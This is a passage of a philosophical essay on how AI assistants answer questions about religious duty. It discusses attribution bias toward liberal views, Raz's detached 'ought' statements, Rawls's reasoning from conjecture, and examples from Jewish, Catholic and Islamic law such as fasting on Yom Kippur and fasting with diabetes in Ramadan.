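A report can also include the scope of a moral claim. In a passage that Oakes quotes, MacIntyre complained that liberal societies absorb objections to liberalism and treat them as debates within it, between "conservative liberals, liberal liberals, and radical liberals". An assistant does this to the Church when it lists the teaching on contraception under "perspectives", as though it were a preference that Catholics have about their own lives. The Church teaches that contraception is wrong for everybody, and a report that includes this at least describes a rival to the liberal view.

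### Which claims get a name attached

Consider a shorter reply to the same woman: "Catholics believe that contraception is wrong. Ultimately, the decision belongs to you and your husband."

The first sentence attributes its claim and the second does not. Yet Paul VI rejected the second, at least as a moral claim, when he wrote in *Humanae vitae* that spouses are not free to act as if they alone decide what is right in passing on life. If the labels were switched, the reply would be "Contraception is wrong. Liberals believe that the decision belongs to the couple." Most readers would call this version partisan, and many of them would find the original neutral. For critics, this is the most damaging evidence that attribution favors liberals, since an assistant that only reported would treat both claims alike.

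A defender might answer that autonomy and consent are simply less contested than religious teaching, and that attribution is for contested claims. This is sometimes right. "Your doctor needs your consent before fitting an IUD" is a matter of law and medical ethics, and the Church does not dispute that patients must consent to treatment. "The decision belongs to you" can also mean only that nobody may legally stop her, which is true. So the examples need some care, but a reader can check an assistant for the pattern in an afternoon:

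1. Write ten questions on which a religious authority and a liberal principle conflict, such as contraception, assisted suicide or marrying outside the faith. Ask each one in a new conversation.
2. Mark every sentence in the replies that tells people what they morally ought to do or may do. Leave out statements about the law.
3. Sort the marked sentences into religious claims and claims about autonomy or consent, and discard any that both sides would accept.
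4. In each group, count the sentences that name who holds the view.

The asymmetry is the share of religious claims with a named holder minus the share of autonomy claims with one. If 18 of 20 religious claims have a named holder and 4 of 20 autonomy claims do, the asymmetry is 90% minus 20%, or 70 percentage points. An assistant that attributes every claim, or none, would score zero. It would be wise to have a second person do the sorting, preferably someone with different views about religion.

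The discarded sentences are useful as a control. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that adult children should help their aged parents. If an assistant writes "Christians believe you should help your parents" when asked about the Bible, but writes "you should respect your parents' choices" without naming anyone, the amount of disagreement doesn't explain the difference. Even a large gap in attribution would not show what anyone intended, because journalists and textbook writers often attribute claims in this uneven way, and a model could pick up the habit from them.

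A report would treat both sides alike if it attributed the liberal claims too: "The Church teaches that contraception is wrong. On a liberal view, the decision belongs to the couple." Ruel's history makes this seem less strange, because he thought the Christian idea of belief had spread to secular causes, so that people now believe in democracy and human rights. Saying who holds each view would also correct the encyclopaedist's habit of presenting his own conclusions as though they came from no particular standpoint.

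But some religious authority somewhere disputes almost every liberal claim, including some that protect people. An assistant that attributed all of them might tell a frightened wife that "on a liberal view" her husband has no right to hit her. Few critics of attribution would want that, and most religious authorities would be appalled by it. An assistant has to state some moral claims flatly, as OpenAI's does about slavery. The asymmetry argument can't show which ones, but it does give developers a reason to ask people outside the liberal mainstream which claims are contested, since liberals are likely to overlook that some of their own are.

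### Reporters who were not liberals

Third-person reporting does not seem to be liberal in itself, because people who were not liberals have long used it. Rabbis have done so for about two thousand years. The Mishnah, the law collection from around 200 CE on which the Talmud is built, records that the school of Shammai had people lie down to recite the evening prayer called the Shema, while the school of Hillel let them recite it in any posture. It also explains that it preserves rejected opinions because a later court may want to rely on them. According to the Talmud, the law follows Hillel's school partly because its members graciously taught their opponents' views along with their own, and put the opponents' views first.

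Catholics use reporting too, and not only in catechisms and leaflets that say "the Church teaches". Thomas Aquinas opened each question in his *Summa theologiae* with the best objections to his own answer. In the 12th century the Persian theologian al-Shahrastani wrote a survey of Muslim sects, other religions and schools of philosophy. He set out to present each group's doctrine as he found it in its own books, without taking sides, though he was a Muslim scholar with firm views about which of them was right.

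These writers did not regard religions as options for an individual to choose among. But they had an advantage over an assistant, because their readers generally knew where they stood. Readers who lack that knowledge may misjudge a writer's views, as happened with the theologian al-Ghazali. In the 1090s he summarized the doctrines of the philosopher Avicenna in preparation for attacking them. The summary reached medieval Europe in Latin, mostly without the preface explaining his purpose, and many Christian scholars took him for a follower of Avicenna. A reader of an AI assistant today might well guess that it has a secular liberal outlook, and a closing line such as "ultimately, it's up to you" would confirm the guess.

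In *Comparative Religion*, Smith held that no statement about a religion is valid unless its believers can acknowledge it, so Muslims had to be able to "say 'amen'" to what he wrote about Islam as a living faith. He allowed that outsiders can discover historical facts that believers don't accept, and that believers may welcome a statement that is merely flattering. Still, the standard separates the replies in this section fairly well. A bishop could accept "The Church teaches that contraception is wrong for everyone, and permits couples with serious reasons to use the infertile days". He could not accept "Catholics believe that contraception is wrong", which he knows to be untrue of most of his parishioners, or "Ultimately, the decision belongs to you and your husband" as a summary of the couple's duty.

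The charge therefore holds against attitude reports given in answer to a question about duty, but not against those given in answer to a question about what people think. It also holds against listing rival positions for someone who has already said which tradition is hers, and against any reply that presents religious claims as someone's view but liberal claims as true. It has little force against a norm report that names the authority, gives its reasons and states how far the claim extends. A devout Catholic might agree that such a report is fair to her Church and still find it a strange reply, because she asked what she should do and it never mentions her.

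## Saying what a tradition requires without endorsing it

A detached answer would at least address her. *Detached Statements* (McBride 2017) quotes the standard example, which comes from Joseph Raz. An Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religion's law very well asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend tells him that he should do such and such. Both know that the friend is telling him how things stand from an Orthodox point of view, not giving his own view of what the man ought to do.

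Raz doesn't say what the advice is, so suppose the man has just eaten a steak and wants ice cream. Many Orthodox Jews wait six hours after eating meat before they eat dairy, so the Catholic tells him, "You should wait until nine." Nobody would call the Catholic a hypocrite if he then ordered ice cream for himself.

In Raz's other example, he is at a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and warns the friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz doesn't think meat is a reason to avoid a dish, and his friend knows this. Another vegetarian could use the same words to make a moral claim.

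The Jewish man doesn't know the rule, while the vegetarian knows his rule but not what is in the dish. People ask assistants both kinds of question, sometimes in one message, as when a Muslim asks whether he may eat a candy and pastes in the list of ingredients.

### Why a legal philosopher needed the idea

Raz was trying to explain how lawyers talk. As a legal positivist, he thought the content of the law depends on its sources, such as statutes and court decisions, and that its moral merit is a separate question. Yet lawyers state the law in words like "duty", "right" and "ought", which are also moral terms. An attorney who thinks a ban on abortion is wicked will still tell a doctor, "You have a duty not to perform this operation."

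Natural law theorists can easily explain the attorney's choice of words, because they trace the law's force to morality. Jeremy Bentham and other early positivists treated sentences like hers as descriptions of fact, such as predictions that the state will punish the doctor. Raz objected that a description leaves out the reason for acting. H. L. A. Hart thought "duty" has a different meaning in law than in morality. Raz disagreed with this too, so he had to explain how the attorney can use a moral word in its ordinary sense without making a moral claim.

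He drew on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that the "ought" statements legal scholars make are descriptions. Carpentier recounts how Hart tried to make sense of this when he visited Kelsen at Berkeley. Hart first suggested that the scholar only mentions the lawmaker's words, as if in quotation marks, but Kelsen rejected this. Hart then compared the scholar to an interpreter in a prisoner-of-war camp. A German officer orders the prisoners to stand, and the interpreter tells them in English, "Stand up!" The interpreter uses the words, but the order isn't his. Eugenio Bulygin, an Argentine legal philosopher, objected that a translation doesn't describe anything. The comparison is also a little uncomfortable for an AI assistant, because the prisoners have to stand up whether or not the interpreter agrees with the order.

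Raz's own solution was that the attorney speaks from a point of view she need not share, that of an imaginary "legal man" whose moral beliefs are identical with the law. He knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and has worked out everything the law implies. When the attorney tells the doctor that she has a duty, the attorney says what the legal man would sincerely hold. Raz regarded the committed version of her sentence as an ordinary moral claim. One could also imagine a Catholic or an Orthodox counterpart of the legal man.

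Landay (2023), in *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language*, argues that nobody could even conceive of the legal man's point of view, because laws have gaps that no amount of knowledge can fill. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, a thief stole valuables from a passenger's private cabin on a steamboat. Precedent made innkeepers liable for thefts from guests' rooms but did not make railroads liable for thefts from sleeping berths, and no rule covered steamboats. There was no answer until a court chose one, so the legal man could not have deduced it.

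Landay allows that the device might still work where the law needs no interpretation, but considers this too limited for a general theory. It would still be quite useful to an assistant, because many everyday religious questions have settled answers. When a question is as new as the steamboat was, the correct detached answer is that the authorities haven't decided it.

### An "ought" with an "if" in it

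Raz rejected the natural reading of the Catholic's advice, which is that it is shorthand for "If you intend to keep Orthodox law, you ought to wait until nine." McBride thinks the advice does contain an unstated "if", but that philosophers have put it in the wrong place.

Let *I* stand for "you intend to keep Orthodox law", *X* for "you wait until nine", and O(…) for "it ought to be that". There are two possible readings:

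- Narrow scope: I → O(X). If you intend to keep the law, then you ought to wait.
- Wide scope: O(I → X). You ought to be such that, if you intend to keep the law, you wait.

On the narrow reading, the "ought" applies only to waiting. If the man has the intention, it follows that he ought to wait, so his intention has created a duty.

McBride shows what is wrong with this using the example of a man who intends to be a serial killer. On the narrow reading, "If you intend to be a serial killer, you ought to murder several people," it follows from his intention that he ought to murder people, but nobody can acquire a duty to kill by planning to.

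The wide reading, O(I → X), blocks that conclusion. It forbids only intending to be a serial killer while not murdering anyone. The man would satisfy this requirement either by murdering or by dropping his plan, but a separate rule forbids murder, so he ought to drop the plan. Deriving O(X) from the wide reading would also require O(I), the claim that he ought to intend to be a serial killer, which is plainly false.

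The man who wants ice cream can also comply either by waiting until nine or by giving up his intention to live by Orthodox law. McBride accepts this, and says that someone who found a requirement wholly objectionable might reconsider his faith. On this analysis, the Catholic can sincerely say "You should wait" because he is only asking his friend to be consistent. He can still be wrong, since whether his friend should wait also depends on what rabbinical law requires. McBride thinks it plausible that people ought to be consistent, but admits that philosophers have not conclusively shown why.

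An Orthodox rabbi would find the analysis odd because, in his view, a Jew who stops intending to keep the law is still bound by it, so he can't comply by giving up. The wide reading treats the man as someone choosing whether to keep the law, which is what critics of third-person reporting objected to. McBride may well be right about how much an outsider can sincerely assert, but the man asked what his religion requires, and it requires him to keep the law whether or not he intends to.

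The analysis also has an odd result for the Catholic woman who asked about IVF. If she doesn't intend to follow her Church on the matter, she already satisfies the requirement and doesn't have to do anything more to comply with "You may not use IVF." That is acceptable when an assistant doesn't know her intentions, but she could easily take the sentence to mean much more.

McBride's killer also shows that detachment doesn't excuse everything. Someone who told him "You ought to murder several people" couldn't defend it by saying they were only speaking from a serial killer's point of view. A more realistic case is a Jehovah's Witness who has lost a lot of blood and asks an assistant whether she may accept a transfusion of donated blood. "You may not" is correct by the standards of her religion, but saying it could contribute to her death. The assistant can tell her the rule, but it should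 say whose rule it is and tell her just as clearly what is likely to happen if she refuses.

### How a listener can tell that the speaker is detached

For McBride, "You should wait until nine" means one thing when the Catholic says it and another when a rabbi does. In *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, Mullins (2017) argues that it means the same in both cases. He relies on the standard account of "ought" in linguistics, on which such a sentence is true if what it says should happen does happen in the best of the relevant situations, as ranked by some set of rules. When a pitcher has thrown four balls, "It ought to be a walk" is true by the rules of baseball, and a spectator who thinks baseball is a waste of time can say it truthfully. Likewise, the Catholic's opinion of Jewish law makes no difference to whether his sentence is true.

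Mullins explains endorsement with an idea from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who noticed that people often convey more than their words mean. If a professor writes in a letter of reference only that a student has beautiful handwriting, readers will conclude that the student isn't much of a scholar. Grice called this an implicature. According to Mullins, people who say "you ought" normally convey by implicature that they accept the rule, because people mostly use such language to guide one another's conduct. Someone who tells a visitor "You have an obligation to take your hat off in church" nearly always approves of the custom, so listeners assume approval without being told.

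A speaker can withdraw an implicature, unlike part of a sentence's meaning, without contradicting himself. In Mullins's example, a speaker tells a friend that the law requires the friend to go to the police, then adds that he personally sees no reason to go. The speaker could instead add, without repeating himself, that there is good reason to go. Changing "you must" to "you have a legal obligation" doesn't remove the implicature, so it comes from what the speaker is stating rather than from a particular word.

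Speakers can say explicitly that they aren't endorsing a rule, as in that example, or they can rely on the common ground, which is what both people already take for granted. The vegetarian knows that Raz eats meat, so Raz doesn't have to mention it. A detached answer therefore misleads when the speaker hasn't said whose rules he is applying and the listener doesn't already know.

An assistant has little common ground with a stranger. One user may assume that software has no religion and read "You may not use IVF" as a statement of Catholic rules. Another may remember that the same assistant told her flatly that slavery is wrong. She knows it makes some moral claims in earnest, and she can't tell from the wording whether this is one of them.

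A speaker who doesn't want to endorse a requirement can add a phrase such as "by Catholic teaching", but Landay points out that such phrases can convey disapproval. If someone asks a friend whether to file a tax return and hears "Legally, you ought to," he may wonder why the friend didn't just say yes, and could reasonably guess that the friend has a low opinion of tax law. Defense attorneys sometimes use such phrases on purpose, to let a client know they disapprove of a law without advising anyone to break it. Landay thinks listeners are generally less likely to infer disapproval than approval, though stressing "legally" strengthens the inference of disapproval.

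"By Catholic teaching, you may not use IVF" might sound faintly skeptical, as "Catholics believe" often does. An assistant can reduce that impression by making the reason for the phrase clear: "You asked what your Church teaches. By its teaching, you may not use IVF."

Landay also doubts that Raz's Catholic is as detached as he looks. The Catholic may want to spare his friend the worry of having broken the law, or think the advice is good on other grounds. Where authorities disagree, he may be giving the interpretation he finds best supported, and then he is endorsing a reading of Jewish law. Even "until nine" involves a choice, because many Jews of German descent wait three hours instead of six. An assistant that picks one custom has taken a position inside Judaism, even if it is neutral about Judaism itself. It should mention the other custom unless it knows which one the man's family keeps.

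### Is a detached answer just a norm report?

The legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida thinks that the "point of view" in Raz's theory is unnecessary. Landay sets out his argument using Raz's example of a Catholic advising an Orthodox Jew, and takes an Orthodox Jew to be someone who believes that people should do what the Torah requires. If the Catholic told him, "From an Orthodox point of view, you ought to do as the Torah requires," this would be useless to him, since he already believes it. He wants to know what the Torah, as the rabbis interpret it, requires in his case. That is a question about the content of Jewish law, and an atheist historian who asked it would get the same information, so adopting an Orthodox point of view adds nothing to the answer. McBride quotes Duarte d'Almeida's conclusion that detached statements are "either pointless or uninformative".

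Swaminathan, in *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Richard Hare thought that moral statements work the same way, and used this as a test. "You ought to keep your promise, but I don't accept that you ought to" sounds absurd, so that "ought" is moral. The Catholic could say "You ought to wait until nine, but I don't accept that rule myself" without absurdity, so by Hare's test his "ought" is not moral. Swaminathan concludes that Raz's examples are non-normative statements, many of them relative to some set of norms, much as "You must move a knight or a pawn first" is relative to the rules of chess.

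Raz would have rejected the test, because he believed people can make detached moral judgments too. But his examples don't prove that they can, since Duarte d'Almeida and Swaminathan can explain all of them as statements about rules.

The vegetarian is a harder case for Raz's defenders. He already knows that he shouldn't eat meat, so he seems to learn only a fact about the food from Raz's warning. McBride replies that such a fact can make an existing requirement apply. If a cook has disguised the meat, the vegetarian learns from the warning that eating the dish would be inconsistent with his own intentions. He does then learn something about what to do, but he would have learned as much from a note reading "contains meat."

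The outcome matters a great deal to Raz's theory of law, which requires statements that are both detached and normative, but it matters less to people who ask an assistant for help. The man at the restaurant doesn't need the Catholic's "should" to have any force of its own, because he already intends to keep the law. If a detached answer is really a norm report applied to the asker's circumstances, we can check it like any other norm report, by looking up the rule and confirming the facts.

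If Duarte d'Almeida is right, the detached answer "You may not use IVF" gives the woman the same information about her Church as "Catholic teaching forbids IVF", except that it also applies the rule to her. Someone who gives the detached answer therefore still speaks from the outside standpoint that critics find in the second sentence.

### Arguing from premises the speaker doesn't hold

A speaker can go further than Raz's Catholic and argue with a believer from the believer's own premises. The American political philosopher John Rawls called this "reasoning from conjecture" in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Rawls thought that citizens should justify basic laws to one another with reasons that people of any faith could accept. Some religious citizens suspect that their faith doesn't allow them to support a liberal constitution. Someone else can start from what she takes to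 be their doctrine and try to show them that it does.

In *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* (2009), the political theorist Andrew March tries at length to say what a tradition requires without endorsing it. He asks whether a Muslim who takes classical Islamic jurisprudence seriously can be a loyal citizen of a non-Muslim democracy. Part of his answer comes from medieval jurists who discussed Muslims entering non-Muslim lands under a guarantee of safety. They held that in return the traveler must not betray his hosts, because Muslims have to keep their agreements. March argues that a Muslim citizen today can regard his obligations to his country similarly.

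Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must say openly that they don't hold the premises and explain why they are arguing from them. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman developed these conditions in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012). On his account, a speaker must disclose that she is an outsider and must also think that her argument succeeds by the standards of the other person's doctrine. An atheist who quotes a verse to a Muslim, knowing that it doesn't support her point, is insincere even if she has told him that she is an atheist.

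These are good rules for an assistant too, but an assistant that followed them could still mislead people, because conjecture has a liberal purpose. The speaker knows which conclusion she wants before she reads the other person's texts. If a passage counts against that conclusion, she can look for one that supports it. She may sincerely believe every argument she uses and still leave out passages her listener would like to know about.

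Defenders can reply that believers do this too. The Conservative rabbis who permitted driving to synagogue in 1950 were worried about low attendance, but that motive alone doesn't refute their reasoning. Other rabbis could read the ruling and object to it, though, as some did, while a user alone with an assistant usually can't tell what the assistant has left out.

Suppose a Muslim woman asks whether she may marry a Christian man. The classical schools of Sunni law forbid it, although they allow a Muslim man to marry a Christian or Jewish woman. A small number of contemporary scholars argue that she may. She is asking what Islamic law requires, so an assistant should begin with the prohibition and present the dissent as a minority view. Someone who started from the belief that people should be free to marry whom they like could begin with the dissenting scholars and defend every sentence,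 but the answer could mislead her about the law. If she later asks for the best Islamic case for the marriage, the assistant can make it, and she will know that it is an argument for the minority view.

A developer can test for this bias by collecting questions on which a tradition has a minority view, some where the minority is more liberal than the majority and some where it is stricter. If the assistant leads with the minority view much more often when it is the liberal one, its detached answers favor liberal views, even if nobody intended that.

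### When the asker loses track of whose standards apply

All of this assumes that people who know the circumstances can separate a speaker's words from the speaker's views. An experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) suggests that they do so only partly. Students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favor). Those who were told that the writer had been assigned a side still rated the writers of pro-Castro essays at about 44 and the writers of anti-Castro essays at about 23. If they had fully accounted for the assignment, the two ratings would have been about the same.

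Those writers were human, and a whole essay gives a stronger impression than one line about ice cream. No published experiment seems to have compared a chatbot's detached and committed religious answers by asking users which of them express its own view. The closest evidence is about whether a chatbot's moral advice influences users. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), showed 767 Americans advice written by an early version of ChatGPT, then asked whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice swayed them even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. The advice wasn't detached, so the study doesn't show how people would take a detached answer. But it is a reason not to rely on users to discount an assistant's "should" merely because they know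 it is a machine.

A woman preparing to convert to Orthodox Judaism is in a weaker position than Raz's Orthodox Jew, because she may not know enough to specify the standards she wants. Suppose she asks whether she may turn on a lamp on Saturday. By Orthodox standards she isn't Jewish until her conversion is complete, so the Sabbath laws don't yet bind her, and "You may not" is the wrong answer, though it sounds right. The Talmud objects to a non-Jew keeping the Sabbath in full, so many rabbis tell candidates to break it in some small way each week. She is learning the rules from the answers she gets, so she is unlikely to catch the mistake.

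A new convert to Islam may not know that it has several schools of law. If an assistant tells him that he isn't allowed to eat squid, he will probably take this for the rule of Islam as a whole. It is the traditional position of the Hanafi school, but the other main Sunni schools generally allow squid. The assistant has to name the school for a newcomer, even though a lifelong Hanafi might find this tedious.

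A detached "you must" works as an order when it is said to a child. Mullins borrows an example from Bulygin in which a babysitter tells a child, "You ought to go to bed now." She is reporting the parents' rule and also getting the child to obey it. The parents asked her to do that, but they may never have asked an AI assistant to, and may not know that the child is talking to one.

Suppose an eight-year-old tells an assistant that his parents didn't take him to Mass on Sunday and asks if he did something bad. "You have to go to Mass every Sunday" states the Church's rule correctly, since the obligation begins at seven, but it is a bad answer by Catholic standards because the Church doesn't blame people for what they couldn't help. An assistant could tell him, "The Catholic Church asks people to go to Mass on Sundays, but it isn't your fault if nobody could take you," and suggest that he talk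 to his parents. Naming the Church also avoids telling him that his parents are wrong if they have stopped attending and haven't yet explained why.

Even an adult who set the terms herself can forget them. A woman might tell an assistant to answer by Orthodox standards while she gets her kitchen ready for Passover. For an hour she asks about ovens, dish towels and oats, and the short answers suit her. Then she mentions that her brother is marrying a woman who isn't Jewish and asks, "Should I go to the wedding?" Many Orthodox rabbis would tell her not to. If the assistant replies "No, you shouldn't", it is following her instruction, but she may have forgotten it and be asking for advice as she would ask a friend. She could also send a screenshot of the reply to her brother, who never saw the instruction.

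It would be silly for an assistant to repeat "by Orthodox standards" in every line about dish towels. It makes more sense to repeat the phrase when the user moves from asking about pots to asking about people, and to ask then whether she wants the same kind of answer. An assistant with a long memory may also go on applying Orthodox standards months after she has stopped observing them.

When a woman with type 1 diabetes asks whether she should fast in Ramadan, an assistant can report what Islamic law requires without endorsing it. The Quran excuses the sick from fasting and tells them to make up the days later, and people who can never do so generally feed a poor person for each day missed. In 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists based in Jeddah, sorted diabetes patients by medical risk and ruled that those likely to suffer serious harm must not fast. Under this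 ruling her religious duty depends on a medical fact, and the assistant must vouch for what it tells her about insulin and blood sugar.

If it says only "You shouldn't fast," she can't tell which part is which. She might take it for a doctor's usual caution and fast anyway, because she thinks God requires it. Salti and colleagues (2004) surveyed more than 12,000 people with diabetes in 13 countries and found that 43% of those with type 1 had fasted for at least 15 days of Ramadan. Their rate of severe low blood sugar rose from 3 to 14 episodes per 100 people a month.

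A better reply would separate the ruling from the medical advice: "The Fiqh Academy rules that you must not fast if it is likely to harm you seriously. Type 1 diabetes often carries that risk, so ask your doctor before Ramadan starts." If she decides to fast anyway, the assistant should tell her to break the fast at once if her blood sugar falls below 70 mg/dL, as plain medical advice without an "according to".

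## The view that only a participant can answer

A detached answer is useful only if the speaker describes the tradition correctly. Some people think an outsider can't, and a machine seems as far outside a religion as a speaker can be. Their objection combines three claims: that an outsider cannot understand a tradition, that he cannot judge a case its books don't cover, and that he has no authority to rule. Someone can accept one and reject the others. A retired judge, for example, still understands the law and can usually tell how a case should be decided, but she no longer has the authority to decide it.

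### Learning a tradition as a second first language

MacIntyre compares understanding another tradition to learning a second first language, which is a demanding standard for outsiders. *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (Cooper, 2015) illustrates this with a stranger who needs a taxi from the station to a hotel. A phrasebook will get her there, because she needs only enough of the language for that errand. MacIntyre called this knowing a second language. She needs more to understand the driver when he makes a joke or quotes a poem, since almost anything in the life of the town may bear on what he means.

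Someone who has learned the language as a "second first language" doesn't translate in her head. She learned it as an anthropologist might, by living among the speakers, and in MacIntyre's phrase became "a child all over again". A child learning its first language has no earlier sentences to match the new ones with. We can tell she has succeeded when she uses a familiar word in a way nobody taught her and native speakers accept it. MacIntyre called this "knowing how to go on and go further". In a moral tradition, it includes seeing which old cases should guide a new one.

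A person with two first languages can also tell when something won't translate. Phrasebooks often give "good deed" for the Hebrew word *mitzvah*, which works for thanking someone who carried your groceries. But suppose a rabbi tells a dangerously ill woman that it is a mitzvah for her to eat on a fast day. A reader with only the phrasebook will think he is praising her kindness. Someone fluent in both languages can compare the Hebrew with the English and see that they differ, because she knows that *mitzvah* means a commandment and that the rabbi would go on to say the woman may not refuse. The phrasebook reader has only the English, which makes sense, so he has no reason to suspect a mistranslation.

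The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anything is untranslatable in a strong sense. We have grounds for thinking a foreign sentence means something only if we can connect it to something we could say ourselves, and if we can do that, we can translate it, just as a patient speaker can explain *mitzvah* in English. Cooper thinks Davidson and MacIntyre disagree less than they seem to. For MacIntyre, an idea is untranslatable only until someone with the right skill extends the language to express it. He thought Thomas Aquinas did this for the philosophies of Aristotle and Augustine.

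Readers can quote MacIntyre on both sides of whether this skill requires a life in the community or only the mastery that such a life usually gives. He described the mind as something people do by touching, pointing, building and answering one another, and a model trained on text does little of this. In *After Virtue* (1981) he also held that people who have never taken part in a practice can't properly judge what is good in it, just as someone who has never played chess can't judge a beautiful game.

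But his test concerns what a speaker can do. Cooper describes the learner as someone who shares a community's beliefs and customs or at least understands them. He thinks the two kinds of knowledge differ by degree, and that a person can partly inhabit the world of ancient Greek, whose community died out long ago. MacIntyre also distinguished understanding a tradition from belonging to it. In the same passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, an adherent is always enacting "some further stage in the development of one's tradition". MacIntyre asked outsiders only for the kind of account an adherent would give, so he didn't require belief. Practice seems more like the usual way to gain mastery than a part of it, though MacIntyre might not have put it that way.

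A language model learns from continuous text in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin as well as English, mostly without pairs of matching sentences, so it is closer to the child than to the tourist with a phrasebook. But a child also learns things that nobody writes down. Haym Soloveitchik, a historian of Jewish law, argued in *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994) that Orthodox Jews once learned their religion mainly by watching their parents, and that they became stricter as they came to rely on books in the decades after the Second World War. Some families began to eat more matzah at the Passover meal than their grandparents had, because scholars working from the texts had calculated a larger minimum. A model trained only on books could well be too strict in the same way. However, many believers now learn from books too, and they are still thought to understand Judaism.

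On MacIntyre's terms, a fair test is a question that the texts don't answer. In *AI and Jewish Law*, Broyde, a law professor at Emory University and former director of the Beth Din of America, an Orthodox rabbinical court, describes a test from 2023. The question was whether a kohen, a descendant of the Temple priests, may give the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is married to a man. Almost nobody had written about this, but Broyde had concluded in his own article that such a man may give the blessing. He gave ChatGPT the relevant rabbinic texts to translate, then asked what it thought.

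The model wrote that even grave sins do not generally disqualify a priest, but that breaking the rules that apply only to priests can. Because the ban on sex between men applies to every Jewish man, it answered that this priest "may technically still be allowed" to give the blessing. Broyde was surprised at how good the answer was. But when he asked for a longer essay on the same question, the model wrote that many authorities would likely consider the man ineligible. A reviewer also pointed out that the model had probably seen a few relevant pieces online. This was only one question, and Broyde, who judged the answer, already had a view on it. The model is also long out of date, and researchers have since scored newer ones on Islamic law. Still, a system that had only a phrasebook could hardly have found the distinction between priestly rules and general ones.

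### Whether a sick man must eat on Yom Kippur

People who understand a tradition can still be bad at deciding cases. Rabbi Michael Abraham, an Israeli Talmud scholar with a doctorate in physics, argues in *Topics in Halakhic Thought* that most people leave out a step when they describe how rabbis decide. They imagine that an expert says whether something is dangerous and the rabbi says what follows from that. Abraham uses speed limits to show the missing step.

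Traffic engineers can estimate the risk of injury at each speed. In an illustration from Abraham's *Jewish Law and Reality*, the risk on a certain road is half a percent at 70 kilometers per hour, 1 percent at 90 and 1.2 percent at 100. Engineers cannot say, as engineers, which of these speeds is "dangerous". Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much before a legislature can set a speed limit. The expert's training therefore covers only the first of the decision's three stages: establishing the facts, choosing a threshold and setting a norm.

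Abraham mentions the fast of Yom Kippur only to illustrate the picture he rejects, but his three stages fit the fast well. It lasts about 25 hours, without food or water. Halakha treats breaking it as one of the gravest offenses, but danger to life overrides it. Suppose a man of 74 had heart surgery three weeks ago, and his cardiologist estimates that if he fasts he has one chance in 200 of a life-threatening complication. The cardiologist doesn't have to be Jewish to supply these facts. *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, a chapter from the code of Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of Chabad Hasidism, gives a non-Jewish doctor's opinion the same weight as a Jewish doctor's.

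Abraham leaves it to the rabbi to decide whether one chance in 200 counts as danger to life, since medical school doesn't teach how much risk halakha allows. He notes that Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading authority of the last century, used ordinary behavior as the standard, so that a risk people commonly take is not forbidden. Peninei Halakha's *Who Determines Danger?*, from a popular series of guides by Rabbi Eliezer Melamed, leaves the decision to the doctor, provided that he is God-fearing. By this Melamed means a responsible person who takes both the holiness of the day and the value of life seriously, whether or not he covers his head.

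Melamed gives a test for a doctor who is unsure whether a patient can safely fast on Yom Kippur. If the doctor found out that day that the patient was fasting, would he break the holy day himself by driving ten minutes to tell the patient to eat? If so, he believes the danger is real, and he should tell the patient beforehand to eat.

This test is the part of the case that best supports people who want a participant to answer. An observant doctor weighs the danger against something he would hate to do. A cardiologist who drives every Yom Kippur learns nothing from asking himself the question, and neither does a language model, which observes no holy days. Either could still try to predict what an observant doctor would do, which is a different skill but perhaps a sufficient one.

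Once someone has decided that the man's life is in danger, the law is clear that he must eat. Under Shneur Zalman's code, others must feed him even against his will. To make the violation less serious, the code has him eat less than the volume of a large date (about two-thirds of an egg), then wait as long as it takes to eat three or four eggs before he eats more. Sefaria's *Gray Matter III, Medical Issues, High Risk Medical Procedures* records a dispute over whether he has to eat this way. The Shulchan Arukh, the standard code of Jewish law, requires small portions if the doctor thinks they will be enough, but a 19th-century rabbi known as the Netziv argued that Maimonides let a person in danger eat without limits.

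So everyone who applies the norm has to check the facts. Sheilot's *Rabbi’s advice for an ill person on Yom Kippur* tells patients to ask their doctors whether they need food, drink or both, how much, and whether it can wait until morning.

The patient also has a say. Shneur Zalman's code weighs his word against the doctors':

| What the patient says | What the doctors say | Result |
|---|---|---|
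| "I need to eat" | A hundred say he doesn't | He eats |
| "I don't need to eat" | One expert says he must | He eats |
| "I don't need to eat" | One says he must, one says he needn't | He fasts |
| Nothing, or "I don't know" | One says he must, one says he needn't | He eats |
| Nothing, or "I don't know" | One says he must, two say he needn't | He fasts, unless the one is a far greater expert |
| "I don't need to eat" | Two say he must, a hundred say he needn't | He eats |

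A patient who asks for food can overrule a hundred doctors. The Talmud, quoted in Sefaria's *Fasting, Health and Decision Making in the Talmud*, bases this on a verse in Proverbs: "The heart knows the bitterness of its soul." Only the patient can feel how weak he is. His word counts for less when he refuses food, because weakness may have confused him. Authorities disagree about patients whose doctors warn against eating. Shneur Zalman would listen to a patient who asks for food even if doctors say it will harm him, while Melamed follows a doctor who thinks eating would endanger the patient's life.

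A machine could apply most of this table as well as a rabbi could. It would have more trouble telling whether the doctor really knows this illness, or whether the man it is talking to is confused. The table also doesn't include the threshold. Abraham's lectures on *Jewish Law and Reality* treat setting the threshold as a skill with right and wrong answers, though with a wide gray area between them. Nobody thinks the speed limit on the highway from Haifa to Tel Aviv should be 250 kilometers per hour, or 10. Rabbis learn the skill by accompanying an experienced rabbi, much as young doctors learn in a hospital. It also seems to fade. In The Jerusalem Post, a former community rabbi writes that he knows as much as he did when he left the job 11 years ago, but now sends even his relatives to colleagues who answer questions every day.

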